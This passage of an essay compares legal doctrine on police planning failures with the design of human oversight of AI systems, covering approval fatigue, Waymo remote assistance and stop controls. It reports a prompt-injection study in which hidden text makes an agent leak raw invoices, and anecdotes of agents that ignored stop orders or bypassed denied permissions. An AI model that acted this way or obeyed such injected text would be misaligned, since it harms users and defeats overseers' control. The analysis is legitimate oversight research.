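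Appeals courts had split on this question well before *Barnes*, as the Fifth Circuit noted in a survey of their rulings. The Sixth Circuit has said that force may be excessive when an officer "unreasonably places himself in harm's way". The Tenth considers whether an officer's reckless or deliberate conduct contributed to the need for force. The Ninth considers poor tactics as one of the circumstances, but they are not enough to establish a violation on their own. The Fourth has held that it does not matter whether the officer acted reasonably in creating the danger. Since *Barnes*, courts may not consider only the last few seconds, but that rule does not settle how much weight the Fourth Circuit should give an officer's earlier mistakes.

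Cynthia Lee, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that an officer's earlier mistakes should count in judging a later shooting. If the inquiry covers all the circumstances and has no time limit, she reasons, there is no good ground for leaving out the officer's own contribution to the danger. She wants judges and juries to be free to weigh it as a factor, so a mistake would not automatically make the officer liable. Under the Ninth Circuit's provocation rule, by contrast, a court could find the shooting itself reasonable and still impose liability because of something the officer had done earlier. On Lee's approach, the earlier conduct helps to decide whether the shooting was reasonable. Criminal law has long done something similar with civilians, who generally cannot start a fight and then plead self-defence when the other person hits back.

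Felix's lawyer made a serious argument for the police side, telling the Supreme Court that an officer "doesn't lose his right to defend himself just because" he has made a mistake. If an officer parks too close to a house and a man comes out aiming a rifle at him, nobody thinks the officer should let himself be killed because he parked badly. Hindsight is also a concern, since almost any shooting looks avoidable if one goes back far enough, for example to the officer's decision to leave the station.

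Courts can address the worry about hindsight as the *McCann* dissenters did, by judging earlier conduct only on what was known at the time. The point about self-defence is harder to answer within the Fourth Amendment. A claim of excessive force leads to a single verdict on the shooting. If the shooting was reasonable, the claim fails, and if it was not, the officer should not have fired. A court therefore has no convenient way to find that the officer was right to shoot but should be liable for having made the shooting necessary. That is often the most sensible conclusion, and courts can reach it more easily under the law of negligence.

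In *Hayes v. County of San Diego* (2013), the California Supreme Court held that an officer's tactics before a shooting are relevant to whether he was negligent. The judge who tried the *Mendez* case thought that, considering the whole episode, the deputies had behaved recklessly. Judge Gould held that *Hayes* gave the couple a second, independent basis for the same damages. That negligence claim did not require a separate constitutional violation.

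California also amended its criminal law in 2019, so that the circumstances relevant to deadly force now include the officer's conduct leading up to it. The same statute provides that officers do not lose the right to self-defence by using reasonable force to make an arrest, which suggests that legislators saw no contradiction between the two provisions. Connecticut went further in 2020 by requiring anyone who decides whether deadly force was justified to consider whether the officer tried to calm the situation and whether any unreasonable conduct by the officer made the dangerous situation more likely.

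These rules still focus on the officer who used force and on what that officer did beforehand. They are much less useful when somebody else created the danger.

### The Harding Street raid

That is what happened in Houston in January 2019, as Clement (2026) sets out in *Tuttle v. Gallegos*. A woman repeatedly called the emergency line and falsely claimed that her daughter was taking drugs in a neighbour's house on Harding Street and that there were guns inside. Two officers went to look and saw nothing suspicious. The tip reached Gerald Goines, a narcotics officer, who swore in an affidavit that an informant had bought heroin and seen a firearm in the house, and that a fellow officer had observed the purchase. None of this was true, but it got him a warrant to enter without knocking.

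Two sergeants reviewed the warrant and the plan for the raid. Goines then led the briefing and told the other officers to expect a woman, an aggressive dog and a man known to carry a gun. Eighteen officers went to the house on 28 January. They announced themselves as they broke down the door, and then shot the dog. Dennis Tuttle, who lived there, exchanged fire with the police, and one of his bullets paralysed an officer. Within eighty seconds, Felipe Gallegos, an officer who had been outside when the shooting started, had killed both Tuttle and Rhogena Nicholas. By the officers' own account, Tuttle had shouted to Gallegos that there were no drugs.

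In 2024 a Texas jury convicted Goines, who did not fire the fatal shots, of felony murder, and he received a 60-year sentence. Under the felony murder rule, a person can be guilty of murder without meaning to kill anyone if, while committing a serious crime, they do something clearly dangerous that causes a death. In August 2026 Goines also pleaded guilty to federal charges.

The families also sued Gallegos, and on 29 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that he had violated no constitutional right. Because there had been no trial, the judges had to resolve most of the disputed facts in the families' favour. They assumed that Nicholas was unarmed, at least eight feet from a wounded officer on the same couch, and just beginning to stand up. They also assumed Tuttle's wounds had left him unable to hold a gun. But Gallegos had seen colleagues fall and did not know who had shot them, and he could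 not have known that Tuttle was unable to hold a gun. Clement concluded that a reasonable officer in his position could have fired at both.

The ruling's reasoning about Nicholas is weaker. The judges counted it against her that she had "defied orders", but they conceded in a footnote that the record did not show that Gallegos knew this. Leaving her defiance aside, Gallegos shot a woman for getting up from a couch in a room where other people had been shooting. That may still have been an understandable mistake in a gunfight, but it is a much closer case than the ruling suggests.

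The judges cited *Barnes* and looked beyond the moment of each shot to the gunfight, which helped Gallegos's case. They gave no weight to Goines's lie, and could hardly have done so under the established test, because a court judges an officer by the facts he could have known. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Gallegos knew the affidavit was false. Removing the time limit lets a court consider more of what the officer experienced earlier in the event, but not what other people knew or did without telling him.

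The families' claims against Goines himself were still pending at the time of the June ruling. The trial judge had already ruled for the city and dismissed the remaining claims against the two sergeants. American law could therefore hold the planner responsible, but the conditions were unusually favourable because Goines had committed a crime that prosecutors could prove. The case is poor evidence of what would happen to a planner who had merely been careless, or to a department in which nobody had checked a colleague's work.

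### How this differs from the European planning duty

Under *Barnes* and *Mendez*, a court must consider the whole encounter. An earlier violation does not make a reasonable shooting excessive, but the person responsible for that violation may have to pay for the injuries that foreseeably followed. The Supreme Court has not decided what follows from a careless earlier mistake that violated no right, and state laws differ.

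None of this amounts to a duty to plan. In *Barnes* the Fifth Circuit disposed of the claims against the county in one sentence, because it had found no violation by Felix. Under American law a county is liable for its own policies, including its training, only if they caused a constitutional violation. In *McCann* the European judges cleared the soldiers but still found the state in breach for the way it had prepared them. The Fifth Circuit counted it in Felix's favour that he "did exactly what he was trained to do", whereas a judge applying the planning duty would ask why he had been trained to do it.

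The two systems also treat knowledge differently. The Strasbourg court can combine what various officials knew, or should have known, to decide whether the state as a whole took appropriate care. In the Harding Street case, it could have considered the false affidavit together with the supervisors' approval, the decision to burst in on two people at home, and the officers' failure to switch on their body cameras before the raid. American judges considered each defendant separately, and most of the defendants had done nothing for which the law would hold them liable.

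The American approach has advantages for establishing culpability. A court can find that a state breached its planning duty without identifying an official who was at fault or establishing that better planning would have saved anyone. Mendez and Garcia, by contrast, had to show which act was unlawful, who had taken part in it and how it led to their injuries. They did so and recovered about $4 million from two named deputies, even though the courts found that the deputies had acted reasonably when they fired.

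## What it means to leave an overseer only harmful options

Judges in Europe and the United States have had to consider what would have happened if someone had acted differently before a shooting, for example if the police had arrested the IRA team at the border or the deputies had stayed out of the shed. To ask the same about a person overseeing an AI system, we must first work out what she could have done at the time and how much harm each option was likely to do.

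An available option is something the overseer can in practice do, given the time, information, skill, authority and controls she has. Doing nothing is always an available option. She faces a forced choice when a competent person in her position, with the information she has at the time, would expect every available option to cause serious harm. Which harms count as serious is partly a matter of judgement, but death and lasting injury certainly do. So does a blackout of 60,000 homes, since some of the people in them will depend on electric medical equipment.

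An organisation leaves an overseer only harmful options when she must choose among harmful options because the organisation removed a less harmful one or failed to provide one it could have provided. Whether the organisation deserves blame also depends on what it knew and what providing the less harmful option would have required.

### Options that exist only on paper

The electricity company might reply that its operator had more than three options. For example, its emergency handbook might still tell operators to isolate the substation by hand, and a command deep in the agent's menus might do the same. One way to test this reply is to apply the four conditions for effective oversight that Ditz and colleagues borrowed from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). That paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, defines the conditions more exactly.

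An overseer has *causal power* if what she does can make enough of a difference to the risk. She lacks it if she has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. She can also lack it when the deadline is very short, for example when an override is open for a split second. The handbook's instruction does not provide causal power, because with the desk closed somebody would have to drive to the substation. The operator's stop button does provide it, since Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are merely unattractive, and stopping the agent is a real option with a terrible result.

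The overseer has *epistemic access* if she knows enough about her situation, including which risks are imminent and which action would reduce them. The menu command doesn't meet this condition if nobody showed it to her or if finding it takes a minute.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on any course open to her and carry it through. Someone who is severely short of sleep may lack it, as may someone whose job is too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. An operator in the fifteenth hour of a shift may therefore have fewer options than she had in the first hour, even with the same controls in front of her.

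*Fitting intentions* means that she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. An operator who knows the menu command and has time to use it, but cannot be bothered, has a safe option and neglects it. Her intentions help explain why she did not take that option, but they do not make it unavailable. The employer may still have influenced those intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may hold back if they think they will struggle to justify the override.

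It is harder to judge whether an option is available when the operator lacks the authority to take it. If she needs a manager's permission and the manager cannot answer within 40 seconds, the option is not available. If a rule forbids something she could physically do, the option is available in a sense, but the company that wrote the rule can hardly blame her for obeying it.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. That responsibility is always for a particular aspect of the world. The operator, for example, could determine who lost power but could not prevent serious harm altogether, so she can be responsible for choosing between the hospital and the homes without being responsible for the lack of a better option. On the same account, several people can be responsible for one risk. The managers met all three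 conditions the year before, when they could have kept the desk. Sterz and colleagues warn that their account is not a blueprint for the law.

People's feelings seem to follow a similar pattern, though feeling less responsible is not the same as being less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash.

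Availability is also a matter of degree. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every mark, and found this ineffective and frustrating. If a wrong mark got through, the fact that they had been free to check everything would be a poor defence for an employer.

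### Missing options and hidden ones

The company removed an option by closing the desk. Suppose it had kept the desk, but a faulty display showed it as disconnected. The operator would see the same three bad options, and her conduct would deserve the same judgement, even though a safe option was a few steps away. The soldiers in Gibraltar were in this position. Holding fire would have hurt nobody, but their briefing gave them good reason to believe that it would hurt people.

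Overconfident information can hide an option, just as false information can. The agent might calculate a one in fifty chance that its plan will cut off the hospital, while the screen shows only that the hospital will lose power. Approving the plan might be by far the best option, but the operator would rule it out.

Medieval church lawyers considered people who mistakenly believed that all their options were wrong. In *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, a review of a book by M. V. Dougherty, Mann describes how they analyzed the case of the men who killed Christ in the sincere belief that he was a blasphemer. The men sinned by killing him, but they would have sinned against their consciences by sparing him. The lawyers held that sparing him was permissible, and that the men were to blame for not knowing this because they had neglected to consult the Apostles and the scriptures.

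That rule would be harsh on overseers, because other people often cause their ignorance. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas offers a better test in his *Summa Theologiae* (reproduced by CCEL, an online library of Christian texts). He says that a man whose conscience errs through inexcusable ignorance is not in a dilemma, because he can "lay aside his error". An operator with 40 seconds to act cannot lay aside an error caused by her own display, but the company's engineers could have tested the display beforehand and corrected it.

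An organisation should choose its repair according to whether an option was missing or hidden from the overseer. It should create a desk that does not exist, but correct the operator's screen if the desk works and the screen shows otherwise. An investigator looking for a missing option should ask what equipment and procedures the organisation could have provided. To find a hidden option, the investigator should compare what people in the organisation knew, or could have checked, with what they told the overseer.

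### Cases that look like forced choices

After an accident, several other situations are easy to mistake for a forced choice, including a choice that was merely hard. An operator who could prevent all serious harm by shutting down a factory at enormous cost might agonise over the decision, but she would have an option that hurt nobody. Uncertainty can also make a choice hard. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) distinguishes situations in which a person cannot tell what is right from those in which everything she could do is actually wrong. For an overseer, though, uncertainty can be enough to create a forced choice. If she knows that one of two buttons is safe and the other will kill someone, but cannot tell which, pressing either one carries a grave risk.

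An overseer makes an honest mistake when a safe option is available and she takes reasonable care but picks the wrong one. It helps to ask whether competent colleagues with the same screen and the same time to decide would have found the safe option. If most of them would have missed it, the option was hidden, and "operator error" is the wrong description. If most would have found it and she wasn't paying attention, she neglected it.

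Some forced choices are tragedies that nobody could have prevented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a careful driver who kills a seven-year-old boy whose sled skids under the car. The driver could not have seen the boy coming and did nothing wrong. An overseer can be just as unlucky, for example if an unprecedented storm destroys the manual desk and its backup an hour before the alarm.

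Before calling an event a tragedy in this sense, one has to look beyond the people in charge at the time. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that the pandemic confronted politicians with dilemmas they had no opportunity to prevent. But governments had often made such dilemmas more likely by cutting health budgets in earlier years.

### Dilemmas that come from earlier wrongdoing

Philosophers use "moral dilemma" for something narrower than a forced choice. In a moral dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, so she does wrong whatever she chooses. Someone forced to choose between harms may still be able to act rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic, and who is right to do so despite the dreadful pain she causes. The operator may likewise be right to stop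 the agent.

Some philosophers deny that moral dilemmas exist. Suppose the operator ought to keep the hospital supplied and also ought to keep the homes supplied, but cannot do both. If two duties combine into a duty to do both things, she has a duty to do something impossible, and many philosophers hold that nobody can have such a duty. Those who deny dilemmas conclude that she never had both duties and only had to choose the lesser harm. Their opponents reject one of the principles in the argument instead. The definition of a forced choice avoids this dispute because it depends on harm, not on whether the person does wrong.

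The dispute has nevertheless produced a useful idea about how people become trapped. Aquinas considers a man who does his duty only to win admiration. The man sins if he acts for that reason and sins if he neglects his duty, but Aquinas replies that he can escape by giving up the bad motive. On Dougherty's reading, which Mann finds well supported, Aquinas thought that only people who had already done something wrong could face a dilemma. Mann doubts that this covers every case. In the Bible, Jephthah vows that if God gives him victory, he will sacrifice the first creature he sees on returning home, which turns out to be his daughter. Aquinas implies in one place that Jephthah should not have kept the vow, but says in another that people must keep every vow.

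The American philosopher Alan Donagan defended a modern version of the idea in the 1970s. Someone who knowingly makes two conflicting promises will have to break one of them. Donagan argued that this doesn't reveal a flaw in morality, because the person got into trouble by acting wrongly in the first place. Thomas Hill, another American philosopher, objects that a moral theory should still give guilty people guidance on how to act rightly from then on. His objection also applies to an operator in a control room, who has to choose the less harmful option regardless of who caused the predicament.

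Aquinas and Donagan both had in mind people who trap themselves, but the operator did not close the desk. The encyclopedia contrasts self-imposed dilemmas with those imposed by the world or other people. Its examples of imposed dilemmas include a camp guard who makes a mother choose which of her children will die, and a student torn between caring for his mother and joining the fight against the German occupation. Grouping all imposed dilemmas together is reasonable for deciding what the trapped person should do, but too coarse for deciding who is responsible, because it combines other people's wrongdoing with bad luck.

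Donagan's idea fits much better if one treats the electricity company as a single agent. The company closed the desk and now, through its operator, has to choose between a hospital and 60,000 homes, so its predicament is self-imposed even though the operator's is not. The Strasbourg court took a similar view of the British state in *McCann*. But some philosophers hold that a group can have obligations of its own only if it has, or should have, a central point from which it makes decisions. A company has one, but a software developer and the electricity company that buys its product do not obviously share one, so the argument is weaker when the developer's decision removed the option.

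### A duty to keep dilemmas rare

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus counted a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. A conflict between two duties therefore does not prove that either is mistaken, since the fault may lie in the circumstances, many of which people can change. Marcus proposed a second-order duty, or a duty about duties, to act so that whenever people ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they can do both. She meant it to guide how people arrange their institutions as well as their own lives.

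The Dutch philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel applied this principle to technology in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (2012), which PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics Course* (2014) reprints. They start from the economist Timur Kuran's definition of "moral overload". Physical and practical constraints leave a person with a set of options, X, and each of her values sets a minimum that an option must reach. The options that reach every minimum form a smaller set, Xm, and she suffers from moral overload when Xm is empty. A forced choice has the same structure, because no available option meets the minimum of avoiding serious harm.

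Kuran listed several ways to cope with overload, such as lowering a minimum for the occasion, avoiding situations that call for a choice, or revising one's values. Van den Hoven and colleagues add another way, enlarging the set of feasible options (X). In one everyday example, a parent feels obliged to go to the new neighbours' house-warming party but has a baby to look after and no babysitter. A baby monitor makes it possible to do both. They conclude that engineers have a duty to ensure that they, or the people who use their products, can do what they ought to do.

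This is the philosophical argument closest to the planning duty. An engineer who designs a switching system with no safe way to stop it fails the operator as well as the customers, because he makes it impossible for her to do her job decently. But the argument is about professional ethics and does not settle who should be liable when engineers fail.

Van den Hoven and colleagues also explain why people might act on the duty. Someone who has had to leave an obligation unmet feels guilt or regret, which gives her a reason to prevent a repetition. The parent can act on that reason by buying a baby monitor. This works badly for oversight, because the operator may feel regret for weeks but cannot reopen the desk, and the manager who could reopen it may feel none. An organisation that relies on regret to improve its designs needs a way to tell the people who control the budget what the operator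 experienced.

### Conflicts that no design removes

One objection is that engineering cannot prevent every conflict. If a network has less power than its customers need, some of them have to go without. A defence lawyer has to keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court, and these duties conflict whenever a client lies under oath. As the encyclopedia notes, it doesn't help her that the duties would never conflict in a world without perjury. The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that no benefit can make up for breaking some moral requirements, and that even these non-negotiable requirements can conflict.

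New technology can also create conflicts. Van den Hoven and colleagues concede that nuclear power reduces greenhouse gas emissions but leaves later generations with the waste, and that parents offered prenatal tests face a decision that earlier parents never had to make.

Marcus's principle is an ideal to work towards, not a duty to abolish forced choices, so the objection does not defeat it. Falling short of the ideal does not make the effort pointless, because a better design can reduce moral overload even if Xm remains empty. For example, engineers may be unable to prevent a power shortage, but they can build the network so that an operator can disconnect homes in rotation and keep the hospital connected.

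A company can also make dilemmas rarer dishonestly, by lowering its moral standards. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom van den Hoven and colleagues quote, points out that people who change their moral code to avoid dilemmas always end up with a less demanding one. If a company stopped classing a four-hour blackout as serious harm, it would report fewer forced choices but hurt just as many people. Comparing designs by the harm they lead to is therefore safer than comparing them by the number of dilemmas.

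### Measuring avoidable harm

The measure proposed here is a simple one, assembled for this purpose, and no known court or regulator uses it. For each design, estimate how many times a year the situation will arise, which for rare events is practically the same as its yearly chance. Multiply that by the expected harm of the least harmful available option. The difference between two designs is the avoidable harm:

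avoidable harm = (n₁ × h₁) − (n₂ × h₂)

Here n is the number of times a year, h is the harm each time, and the subscripts mark the existing design and the safer one. Both n and h should be estimates that a careful designer could have made in advance. If the design misleads the overseer, h is the expected harm from whichever option looks least harmful to her. Better information can therefore make a design safer without any new equipment.

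Suppose the dangerous overload happens once in ten years, and casualties are people killed or seriously injured. If the operator approves the agent's plan, there is a 30% chance that the hospital loses power, which would cause ten casualties, so the expected number is three. If she stops the agent or does nothing, the blackout causes two casualties. With the manual desk, she could isolate the substation, and the expected number would be 0.1, allowing for the few homes affected and the chance that she makes a mistake.

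| Design | Times a year | Casualties each time | Casualties a year | Avoidable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk closed | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | – |
| Desk kept | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Desk kept, one alarm a year | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Desk kept, three alarms a year | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

With the same number of alarms, keeping the desk prevents 0.19 casualties a year, or roughly one every five years. The calculation also separates the effect of the design from that of the operator's decision. If she approves the plan, the expected harm is three casualties. Of these, 0.1 would have occurred even with the desk, 1.9 are due to its closure, and one is due to her choosing the worse button.

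All these figures are invented, and real ones would be uncertain, especially for events that have never happened. The measure also adds up every casualty on one scale, which Tessman would reject if nothing could offset some of the harms. And it leaves out the cost of the desk, which a court would want to know before calling the company negligent.

The last two rows of the table allow for false alarms. The desk takes 20 seconds to use, and engineers might want a wider margin than a 40-second warning allows. They could make the agent hand over earlier, on weaker signs of trouble, but then many of the alarms would be false. The operator could not tell which, so she would isolate the substation each time, with a small risk to the people it supplies. At one alarm a year, the desk would still prevent 0.1 casualties a year. At two, it would have no advantage, and at three, the design with the desk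 would do more harm than the one without. If frequent false alarms also made operators careless, so that each use of the desk did twice as much harm, the advantage would disappear at one alarm a year.

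## How AI systems take options away from the people overseeing them

The electricity company in the example took an option away by deciding to close a desk. Overseers more often lose options without anyone deciding it, because an alarm comes too late or requests pile up faster than people can answer them. Some of these changes leave the overseer with a forced choice, while others leave a safe option in place but make her more likely to miss it. As before, the choice is forced if a rested and competent colleague at the same screen would not have found a safe option in time.

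### Too little time

An overseer has to notice an alarm, understand it and carry out a response. An option is available only if these steps fit into the warning time:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ warning time

Isolating the substation from the old manual desk took 20 seconds, so a 40-second alarm left the operator 20 seconds for everything else, which may not have been enough. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people judging requests from an AI agent, such as a request to send someone a file. With the most helpful of four screens, the median decision took 33 seconds. A trained operator may be quicker at a task she knows, but if she needed close to that long, she would have needed an earlier alarm to isolate the substation in time, even if the company had kept the desk.

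A short deadline produces a forced choice when letting it pass and guessing are both likely to do serious harm. The operator can't safely let the deadline pass, because the protective equipment will then disconnect the homes. If a system can wait safely, a slow overseer causes only delay. An agent that needs permission to send an email, for example, can wait all afternoon.

### Too many requests for approval

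People who approve one request after another tend to stop reading them closely, which is called approval fatigue. Two controlled experiments from 2026 measured how well people judge an agent's requests, but neither lasted long enough to cause this fatigue.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action. They spent about eight seconds on each decision and blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten, including all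 seven unrequested ones, for participants to decide. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's, mainly because they chose "ask" for four rules in five and then approved most of the assistant's requests.

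The second and third groups did no better even though they answered only ten or eleven prompts each, which suggests that the number of prompts was not the main problem. People evidently let a lot through even when they are fresh, and cutting the number of prompts does not by itself make them more careful. Yan's figures probably overstate the failure, though, because most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, outside the random assignment.

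Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen would help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into the file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. Nothing about the request looks wrong, because the user has approved both the recipient and the tool.

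Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. The first screen showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but stated their combined effect in a sentence or two, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

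| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Oversight worked fairly well here. People with the fullest information approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those with the least, and they still approved most of the safe ones. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, so the gain may come mostly from having the facts and only slightly from how they were arranged. The volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, because half the requests were unsafe. An overseer at work who sees one unsafe request in a thousand will find it harder to stay alert.

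The better screen also took twice as long to use, 33 seconds per request instead of 16. An overseer handling a hundred requests an hour would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. If a company improves the screen without reducing the number of requests, its staff may stop reading it.

According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), some people turn on a mode that approves everything an agent does because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The paper examines 290 reports about agents and files, and counts problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. These reports cannot show how often approval works, since people seldom write one when nothing goes wrong.

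One alternative is to check selectively. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants who were frustrated by checking everything were more positive about learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline answers. Another is to let software block the clearest violations. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where a file's contents came from, and it detected 89.2% of the violations in their test set. When they let it block actions on its own, the share of attacks that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Unlike human overseers, the monitor doesn't get tired, but it might do worse outside the test scenarios, which the researchers wrote themselves.

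Nearly everyone in these studies could safely press "deny". Too many requests therefore usually make mistakes more likely without leaving overseers only harmful options. The exception is when delay is dangerous and the queue is too long for anyone to clear in time.

### Remote assistance in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in the city. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The car then waits for the answer, which may come from an office in another country.

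Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the state commission that regulates taxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above normal, the answers slowed down, and some cars stood still at junctions on already congested streets. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

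A queue like this can build up quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 come in. Even if the assistants never slow down, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next request will take seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant.

On an ordinary day this hardly matters, because cars run into difficulties at different times for unrelated reasons, and a small staff can serve a large fleet. Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. A power cut can cause hundreds of cars to request help at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published days after the power cut, acknowledges that the company set its confirmation rules during "early deployment" and was now revising them to suit its current size.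 It adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how close such a system normally runs to its limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless vehicle companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. The report also emphasizes signal delays, which at Waymo average 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas. Such delays would matter greatly to someone steering a car remotely, but they matter much less to someone answering a query from a stationary car, and they are trivial compared with waiting minutes in a queue.

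*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's account, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

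The city admitted that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, but some had ordinary causes such as traffic, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. But a car that eventually drives on may still have held up an ambulance.

Each assistant had a safe answer for the car on the screen, but none could reach the cars further back in the queue in time. If the assistants had approved every request unread, they would have sent cars through dark junctions without checking that it was safe, but handling the requests properly in turn left other cars blocking the streets. As a group they had something very like a forced choice, even if most of the individual delays did no serious harm. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone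 had to free them in the right order, which is hard to do when remote assistance treats each car separately.

People who made decisions earlier had better options. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It had at least one earlier warning about its hotline. According to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during an emergency in June 2025 without an effective response, until the mayor texted the company. Waymo should have learned from that episode that its phone line could fail in an emergency, though it was a much weaker warning about how dark traffic lights would affect the queue of cars.

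### A stop control with no fallback

Suspending the service did not end the disruption. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Some people may have reported late, and the power was still out, but one would expect disruption to continue because suspending rides does not remove the cars from the road.

A stop control halts what a system is doing but changes nothing else. Designers of driverless cars plan for this with a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over at the side of the road. The Markey report observes that this plan assumes the car can get there without help. In heavy traffic it may not be able to, and the overseer then has to leave the car where it is or send it on. Either may be dangerous.

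Sometimes the fallback when an AI system fails is another organisation's staff. According to a summary of a city hearing by the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation planning agency, officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too heavily on emergency workers to move its disabled cars. These workers are least available when the company needs them most. The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from that Saturday morning, compared with a daily average of 507.

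Software agents can also be hard to stop. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to check with her before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, describes someone who refused several of an agent's requests, saw it continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. These two anecdotes do not show how common the problem is.

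The lack of a fallback leads more directly to a forced choice than any other mechanism. Better attention or training would not help the overseer, because people get hurt even when the stop button works as it should. If the button does nothing, she has to accept whatever the system does next.

### Outputs that hide uncertainty

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It does more damage when the screen shows a conclusion without indicating how doubtful it is. To guard against this, Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor a third verdict, "unknown", to return when evidence was missing instead of treating the action as safe. However, they also cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a clearer display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also made them confident when they were wrong.

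The wording of a system's question can also hide doubt. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that there was no crash and that six vehicles in all passed the bus, several of them driven by people.

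The assistant could have safely kept the car where it was, so this was a mistake and not a forced choice. It also shows how two checks can fail together. Waymo told Markey's office that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestion, but this car, which was uncertain enough to request help, went ahead once it had an answer.

A more serious gap arises when a car makes a mistake without registering any uncertainty. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of Route 101 that was closed for construction. Around the same time, another appeared to try to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the state's motor vehicle department barred the company's cars from freeways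 starting 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents and began bringing them back on 29 July. The department blamed the cars' repeated entry into construction zones, not the remote assistants. That makes sense, because an assistant who helps when a car requests it can do little about a car that has treated a closed lane as open. By the time the assistant learns of the mistake, the car may be among the workers, where stopping and driving on are both risky.

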